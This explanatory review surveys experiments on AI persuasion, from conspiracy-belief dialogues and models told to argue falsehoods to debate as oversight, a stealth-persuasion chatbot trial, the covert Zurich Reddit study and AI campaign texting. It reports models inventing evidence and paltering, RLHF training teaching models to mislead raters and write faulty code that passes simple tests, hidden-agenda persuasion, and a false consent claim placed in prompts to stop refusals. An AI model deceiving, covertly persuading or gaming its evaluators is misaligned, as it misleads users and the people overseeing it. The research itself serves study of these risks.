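The claim that AI persuades mainly through information therefore has good support for opinions but not for actions. Even the facts prompt raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, but there is no sign that facts work better than the other strategies. All eight strategies fell within 7.5 points of each other, so most of the effect may have come from something they shared, such as several minutes spent discussing the petition with an AI that was trying to get a signature. The researchers also asked the control group to sign, so the request alone can't explain the effect. But no group read a short written appeal instead of having a conversation, so we can't tell how much the back-and-forth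 mattered.

An exploratory analysis also found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. If that holds up, a campaign for free buses would do best to give sceptical residents facts about ridership and ask supporters when they plan to sign.

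## Experiments on whether truth has an advantage

Most of the experiments so far can't show whether true claims persuade better than false ones, because they ask for opinions on issues with no right answer, such as free buses or the pension age. To test this, researchers have models argue both sides of questions with known answers. On average, models that are free to lie have moved people about as far towards falsehoods as towards the truth. Truth has had an advantage when false claims were harder to use.

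### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories as a way to meet needs, such as a sense of control, which would make it resistant to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that most rebuttals were too general. Two people who think the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 may rely on different evidence, and a standard leaflet may address neither person's.

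Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summed up each theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The model then responded to each participant's evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

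Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, nearly three-quarters of the people who had discussed their theory still thought it at least as likely as not. The other 27.4% ended up rating it below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The effect lasted unusually well. Costello and colleagues found no detectable fading after ten days or two months, which they take as a sign that people had thought the arguments through. By contrast, GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions in the 2025 *Science* study more than halved within a month. The difference in subject may also matter, because someone who learns that a famous photograph was faked has a lasting reason to doubt a theory that relied on it, while people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate.

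A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and the other as misleading. The model didn't detectably lower belief among the 1.2% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. This is weak evidence that the method favours truth, because with so few people the results are consistent with anything from a 39-point fall in belief to a 52-point rise.

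These figures come from the original paper, which the researchers have since corrected. *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not applied the screening rules described in the paper, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data for 748 and 1,346 participants. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and remains present after two months.

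Replications have made the finding more secure. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The other follow-ups came from teams that overlap with the original one. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect survived most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the effect also held when the researchers presented the AI as a human expert.

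### Beliefs about stolen elections

Many Republicans treat doubts about the 2020 US election as part of their political identity, and short fact-checks have mostly failed to change their minds. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud. One version of the AI tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another appealed to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, so the reasons made a difference. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers, although it also had the most room to fall.

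Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, gave 871 Republicans a course in the four days before the 2024 election. Participants worked through about 24 modules on subjects such as how officials track ballots, and an AI tutor explained the material. The control group took a similar course on the branches of government. The researchers rewarded both groups for learning the facts and told them there was no reward for changing their beliefs.

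Confidence in US elections rose 9.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group, and 14.7 points among people who started below the midpoint. The effect was still there two weeks later, after the election. Since the AI only explained the modules, the result is better evidence about the effect of accurate information than about AI persuasion.

Lighter treatment had a much smaller effect. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) randomly split 5,432 registered voters into two groups. GPT-4o warned one group about false rumours, such as that thousands of dead people were on the voter rolls, and gave the other neutral material on subjects such as making a plan to vote. Both groups then read real articles that spread the rumours. On a scale from 0 to 10, the warned group agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the other group,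 and 0.20 points less after the election. A plain article seemed to work about as well as a chatbot, but only about one in nine participants got the article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

In all these experiments, the AI argued for the position the evidence supported. The results show that accurate information can correct false beliefs, even ones tied to a political party, but a model arguing for the rumours might have been just as persuasive.

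### When the model argues for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

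The first study used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models. Except in the third study, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence, whichever side they argued.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | After arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
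|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against the theory. Its ordinary safeguards rarely stopped it from promoting the theory, which it tried to do in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers asked it to. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. They had chosen theories they already found half plausible, so a model that agreed may have been more pleasant to talk to.

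The true side more often led people to give up their theory, an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Small shifts were more common with the false side.

Models that lied more weren't reliably more persuasive. When the models promoted a theory, Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief less. This may be partly because Gemini didn't argue for the theory in about 12% of conversations, compared with 3% for Claude.

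Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as it was without the accuracy instruction.

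It could still mislead by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot would do this if it left out the next city's new buses. In all three GPT-4o studies, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations arguing for a theory raised belief in it, so a fact-checker who judged each claim separately would miss much of the problem.

The comparison between studies isn't randomised, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two. But the fourth study supports the same conclusion. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average.

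### Corrections and what people would share

After the experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information. They then immediately talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The new beliefs were therefore easy to undo under nearly ideal conditions, but a person misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get a correction that was either as quick or as well informed.

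The fourth study also asked people to write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Conversations with Claude, Grok or Gemini in favour of the theory raised supportive posting by less than 9 points, and each of those increases could be due to chance.

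The gap appeared even among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a falsehood that an AI promotes in private conversation might spread less than its effect on belief implies. But nobody in the study actually published anything, and people may be less careful on a real platform where their friends already share the theory.

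### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and the participants were undecided by design. Liu and colleagues used ordinary quiz questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful and weren't allowed to search the web.

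People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. The table shows how much each persuader changed that score. A later study tested DeepSeek v3 using partly different questions, and people working alone scored 75.3% on those.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 pp | −15.1 pp |
| Paid humans | +7.8 pp | −7.8 pp |
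| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 pp | −17.5 pp |

It looks as though the models misled people more effectively than they helped them. However, a persuader arguing for the right answer could improve only the 29.8% of answers that would have been wrong, while one arguing for the wrong answer could spoil the other 70.2%. Allowing for this, Claude's net effects were

right answer: 12.2 ÷ 29.8 = 0.41

wrong answer: 15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 0.22.

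Claude therefore corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and turned about 22% of those that would have been right into wrong ones. Human persuaders corrected 26% and turned 11% wrong. By this measure truth had an advantage, probably because many people who would have answered correctly knew the answer, while many of the others were guessing and had little reason to resist persuasion.

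Quiz takers also learned to distrust the models. Claude's success in promoting wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't detectably change. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that a persuader who lies about things people can judge for themselves loses influence on other questions too. A persuader who lied only about things nobody could check wouldn't lose influence this way.

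### Debate before a judge

In a structured debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but it also tests whether the true answer wins when both sides have equally able advocates.

An honest debater might win because they can expose an opponent's false claims. Suppose one debater says that ridership in a neighbouring city rose only on the lines with new buses, when it also rose on the old lines. The other can quote the passenger counts for the old lines, and the judge needs to check only those counts. If every false case has a weak point like this, the honest debater only has to find it and show it to the judge.

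Sometimes, though, neither debater can find the weak point. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. For example, a forecast of bus ridership might depend on 40 calculations, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the forecast is too high without knowing which calculation is wrong. A judge with time to check two calculations at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can point out that nobody has found one.

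Theorists have looked for debate rules that protect the honest side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes "doubly-efficient" debate, a 2023 design in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. That result applies to idealised debaters, so how real models and judges behave has to be tested by experiment.

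The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. The quiz had much the same design. Averaged across advice for right and wrong answers, people scored about 69% with advice from Claude and 70% with advice from other people, no better than the 70% scored by those working alone.

In early experiments by Irving and colleagues, debate helped a judge with limited information classify images more accurately. But in two 2022 studies, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results in 2024. Their debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see and quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with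 60% and 48% without debate. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by having them draft several arguments and use the one preferred by a model standing in for the judge. This made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more.

Much of this success probably comes from the story being hidden from the judge, because a genuine quotation is easy to check and hard to explain away. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was less capable than the debaters.

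Later studies have moved beyond hidden stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study, used disputed factual claims about subjects such as Covid-19. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 70.7%. A model may have learned the answers to questions about Covid-19 in training, so these similar scores don't show that debate helped people and models equally.

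*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges. The debaters had three rounds, could use rhetoric as well as logic and were not allowed to concede, so the judges could not rely on either side to admit a mistake. The finding fits the mixed results that Kenton and colleagues got with AI judges. It also means that an experiment with AI judges alone is a poor guide to whether people would recognise the true side.

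According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. This helps truth only when the model's beliefs are correct, since a model would presumably have the same advantage when arguing for a mistaken belief.

### Learning to look right

In the next experiment, nobody told the models to mislead anyone. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kinds of answer that score well. The raters can reward only what looks right to them, so when a question is too hard for the model, the model can still raise its score by making a wrong answer more convincing.

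Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers from the model before and after this training were correct. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 points on programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming problems, it learned to write faulty code that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

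The time limit matters because someone with an hour and the whole text would catch more of the errors. Later work has found related effects without hurried judges. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues measured how often models make statements with little regard for whether they are true, including vague claims, unsupported claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Training on human feedback made this behaviour significantly worse.

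The reward model in the *Science* study, which openly rewarded persuasion, also lowered accuracy, though only slightly. In both cases the training signal came from people's reactions, with no separate check on the facts. Adding an opponent may help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate improved the rewards weak judges gave to stronger models. A convincing wrong answer is most likely to earn a high score when the judge is weaker than the model.

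### Conditions that have favoured truth

Truth has had the clearest advantage in changing beliefs when the persuading model did not lie, either because it was instructed not to (GPT-4o) or, apparently, because of its training (GPT-5.2). Listeners who already knew the answer also resisted falsehoods, and catching a model in one error made people less willing to believe it later. In debates, the true side did best when it could point to evidence the judge could verify.

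An undecided person talking to a single model that was free to invent evidence had none of these protections, and truth had no advantage on average. People outside the laboratory are also often undecided and unable to check what they are told. A resident who asks a chatbot whether free buses worked in another city usually doesn't know the answer, has no opponent to point out what the chatbot omitted, and may never find out if the answer is wrong.

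## Field experiments in ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments so far, people had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Most people use chatbots for help with other things, and one fear is that chatbots will add covert persuasion to their answers. Jacob Teeny, who studies the psychology of persuasion, gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Two field experiments, one on a chatbot and one on Reddit, have tested covert persuasion, with very different results.

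### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search and voice. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After participants had spent about four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

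- **Stealth (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Overt (632 people):** participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

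The stealth instruction allowed the chatbot to raise UBI at most once in a conversation, and only if an opening came up. It had to make its case in a sentence or two. For example, it might tell someone worried about losing their job to automation that regular payments to everyone are one idea for dealing with the problem, then give a reason to like or dislike it.

The researchers chose UBI because they expected it to be an easy case. Many Americans have no firm view of it, politicians rarely discuss it, and it fits into conversations about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had.

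The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups got both features, so the comparison stayed fair. Exposure rose to 60% by the end, a level that would have taken another eleven weeks to reach at the earlier pace. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Even with these measures, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

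| | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 pp | 21 pp |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The index result only just passed the preregistered test, and the 1 percentage point effect could easily be due to chance (the data are compatible with anything from −1.6 to 3.7 points). Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no sign that one was building up.

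### How much does low exposure explain?

If the 40% who never saw a mention of UBI were unaffected, the other 60% must account for the whole average:

0.034 = 0.60 × effect per exposed person + 0.40 × 0,

so the effect per exposed person was 0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 SD. That is about a sixth of the overt effect, so low exposure explains only a small part of the gap.

Velez and colleagues did a stricter version of this calculation. Not every mention of UBI supports the assigned side, so they counted only participants who had at least one conversation with a mention that did. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of such participants by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per recipient. The data are compatible with effects up to 0.136 SD, which is still well under half of 0.36.

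The stealth messages were much weaker than the overt ones. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the overt conversation. A passing remark also gives the user no reason to raise an objection, so the chatbot has none to answer. More remarks didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but their views changed no more.

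Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a stealth message might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect per recipient was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data and didn't use a random subset of people, but it suggests that fading explains part of the gap. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 *Science* study, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD within a month.

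The result is unlikely to be due to the models being poor persuaders. In a separate test, each of the platform's two models discussed universal basic income with paid volunteers in a single overt conversation. DeepSeek V3.2 shifted the volunteers' views by 0.56 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted them by 0.82.

Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased (by about 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the other groups during the experiment, though they may have stayed because they were paid. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people per conversation, but more users would notice the persuasion.

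### The covert experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask for arguments. They used more than 30 accounts to post AI-written replies without telling users or moderators. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

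*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three kinds of reply. Some used only general instructions. Others also drew on a profile of the poster, in which a second model had guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A third kind came from GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. In each case the system produced sixteen candidates, a model judged them against each other in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay.

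The instructions also included the lie that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to the news site iAfrica. The lie was probably meant to stop the models from refusing.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They found that the AI claimed a personal identity in 42.9% of the comments and cited outside sources in about three-quarters. Compared with human replies on the forum, the AI's were more adversarial and relied more on citations than on experience.

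According to 404 Media, the researchers said that their comments had won 137 deltas and more than 20,000 upvotes. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. They claimed in a draft paper that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human users, and that nobody on the forum had said they suspected AI wrote the comments.

### The objections and the withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in late April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the dispute. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Critics mainly objected that people had been deceived in an experiment they had not agreed to join, some of them while discussing painful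 matters with a supposed fellow victim. Another researcher, Sara Gilbert, worried about the forum, which works only if users believe they are arguing with people.

The researchers said in their defence that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that users of the forum ask for arguments against their views. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied.

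The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. This answers only part of the researchers' defence, since old discussions can't show whether a live poster would change their mind. But the need to hide which comments came from AI doesn't explain why the researchers never asked the moderators for permission. It also doesn't explain the false identities, which went well beyond failing to disclose that the author was a machine.

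The university's ethics commission had approved the study. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to oppose publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings important. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university promised stricter reviews, and a spokesperson told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

### What the unpublished results can support

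The archived comments and public deltas are good evidence that AI can change the stated opinions of people on a real forum who are unpaid and unaware of it. The evidence that it performed three to six times as well as humans is much weaker. No journal has reviewed the analysis, and it compares the AI with users who chose which posts to answer and when. Tan and colleagues found that the first replies to a post do much better than later ones, so a system that answers promptly could beat most users without arguing any better. The AI also posted the best of sixteen drafts, while most people write one.

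A delta doesn't show how much someone's opinion changed or whether the change lasted. We also can't tell how much the lies helped to persuade people. The released archive doesn't record which model or method produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the comments contained, not which ones were persuasive. To measure the effect of an invented identity, researchers would have to post otherwise identical arguments with and without one, which would mean deceiving people again.

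The two field experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their participants were doing different things. Posters on ChangeMyView had asked strangers to argue against their view and then read the replies, while the voters in the UBI experiment were planning trips and checking facts.

### Persuasive techniques without a persuader

Chatbots may also influence people without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for this in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took 40 popular Reddit requests for information or advice on mental health, politics, marketing and general knowledge. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as asking for facts, arguing or venting. Another model checked the replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

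The chatbots were not instructed to persuade, but they used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of the top human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, found in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human ones. Human commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. In the mental health conversations, the models used encouragement instead, in 53.1% of replies.

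The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques is broad. If someone asks why their bus is always late and the chatbot gives a sensible reason, that can count as an appeal to logic. Longer replies also have more room for a technique. Simulated users have no opinions to change, and Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive.

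When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing (presenting the facts from a chosen angle) rose by 18.4 percentage points, while prompts for the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points. So an ordinary chatbot already argues in the factual style that changes opinions in experiments, but it prompts the user to reflect more often than one told to persuade.

The UBI experiment's control group used an ordinary chatbot, which presumably had the same habits. The 0.034 SD is therefore the effect of adding a hidden goal, and the experiment couldn't detect any influence that ordinary chatbots have on all their users.

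### Why laboratory effects shrink

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part. Usage figures support this. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. AI makes the arguing itself almost free, but campaigns still have to pay for attention, so the saving is modest. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter when the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

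Results also depend on who takes part. Laboratory volunteers have agreed to hear an argument, and people who post on ChangeMyView are asking others to challenge their views. People who bring up politics with a chatbot on their own are probably the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

Competing messages are a weaker explanation of this result. Experiments usually measure people's opinions just after they have heard one side, before they hear replies from friends, the news and rival campaigns. Those replies may partly explain why effects fade, but hardly anyone was campaigning about UBI in the summer of 2026. The gap between laboratory and field could well be wider on immigration or abortion, where people hear the other side every day.

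People may believe a familiar assistant more readily than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, and participants' trust in the UBI chatbot rose a little in the first month. The stealth effect was larger among those who trusted it (0.060 SD against 0.021), though the difference could be due to chance. But a user who detects a hidden agenda may discount everything else the chatbot tells them.

### The case that field experiments understate the danger

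Velez and colleagues limited their chatbot in ways that a determined persuader wouldn't. They gave it a short instruction on a single issue and no extra training in persuasion. Participants had also consented to a study in which they might see persuasive material. A company could train its model to persuade, draw on years of a user's conversations and return to a subject as often as it liked.

The AI in the Zurich experiment could also lie. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the experiment is more realistic than most because it was unethical, since the persuaders we should worry about will deceive people too. Linch notes that OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, whereas GPT-4o reached the 98th percentile of real users in the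 live experiment.

That comparison is weak evidence because one figure comes from raters judging written arguments and the other from deltas in a withdrawn draft, and the live system also had profiles, fine-tuning and a choice of sixteen replies. Linch counts deception, relationship-building and the ability to seize attention as parts of persuasion, and places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional, mainly because their visible effects on the world are much smaller than the laboratory results would suggest.

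A less noticed result from the UBI researchers is perhaps better evidence for concern. In July 2026, before the main experiment, they paid their participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave half of them both sides, but secretly argued to the other half that social media is good for mental health and left out the harms. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the stealth effect on UBI, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

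Here the user had already raised the subject, so the chatbot didn't have to introduce it. A company could likewise influence opinion by slanting its chatbot's answers to questions people already ask. According to Anthropic's figures, about one in 17 US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The effect of the social media prompt had fallen to 0.03 SD by nine weeks and was no longer detectable, but the prompt had run for only nine days. A company could leave one in place for years.

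## Case reports from campaigns, influence operations and chatbots

Journalists and AI developers have documented many real-world attempts to influence the public with AI. Some of their reports show how many people the attempts reached, but without control groups, the reports provide little evidence about how the attempts affected people.

### Texting voters

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the chatbots as LLMs that campaigns load with approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate from West Virginia, is "personally pretty against AI" but used them because he wanted another way to make voters feel heard.

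A Republican strategist explains in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that a person nearly always writes and sends the first campaign text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. The largest documented case was in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election of April 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The texts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and offered answers from a "virtual assistant".

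Two other sources give reply rates for single campaigns. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes one from CBS's reporting. CMOtech published the other, a company's own figure for a campaign focused on Washington.

| Campaign or company | Texts or people | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | More than 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 (about 0.9%) |
| Vector Political, all its campaigns in 2026 up to July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) |
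| Campaign in CBS's reporting | Not given | 1.7% |
| Washington-focused campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% |

Vector Political, which sells AI texting, also told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. That fits its totals only if each person received four to twelve texts. This is possible, since one voter in Ohio complained of getting up to five political messages a day.

Few people who reply stay long. Vector said 10–20% of them exchange ten or more texts, and Tadepalli reports that 10–20% of the people who answered the campaign in CBS's story stayed engaged for an hour or more. The Washington-focused campaign brought in 115 donations, about one for every 600 texts, and some donors might have given anyway.

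We don't know how typical these campaigns are. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients prefer not to talk about it. Most political consultants still seem to use AI mainly for office work. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026), 38% of members named drafting proposals and other internal documents among AI's most valuable uses. Writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals was named by 20%, down from 26% a year earlier.

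### Why reach matters

A hypothetical campaign shows what these reply rates do to an effect measured in an experiment. Suppose it texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% of them reply. Suppose also that talking to the chatbot raises support for the candidate by 10 percentage points among those 1,700 people, and that the text has no effect on anybody else. The average effect over the whole list is

0.017 × 10 + 0.983 × 0 = 0.17 pp,

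which is 170 extra supporters. An advertisement that moved its viewers by just one point would do as well if 17% of the list watched it.

Ten points is probably an overestimate. In the experiment before the 2024 US election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The same effect on repliers here would average 0.07 pp across everyone texted. If only the 10–20% of repliers who keep talking are affected, even a 10-point effect on them would average at most 0.034 pp. Unwanted texts may also put people off. If the message lowered the candidate's support by 0.2 points among the 98.3% who ignored it, the campaign would have done better not to send it.

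None of this shows that the chatbots argue badly, because the AI never argued with the people who didn't reply. They ignored a text that a person had usually written. A shift of 0.17 points could also decide a very close race.

### Tadepalli's argument from the midterm results

Tadepalli argues that if campaigns had superhuman persuaders, the election results should show it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have gained ground late in the race and beaten their polls. Instead they lost heavily, and the polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world, mainly because people in studies have already agreed to listen.

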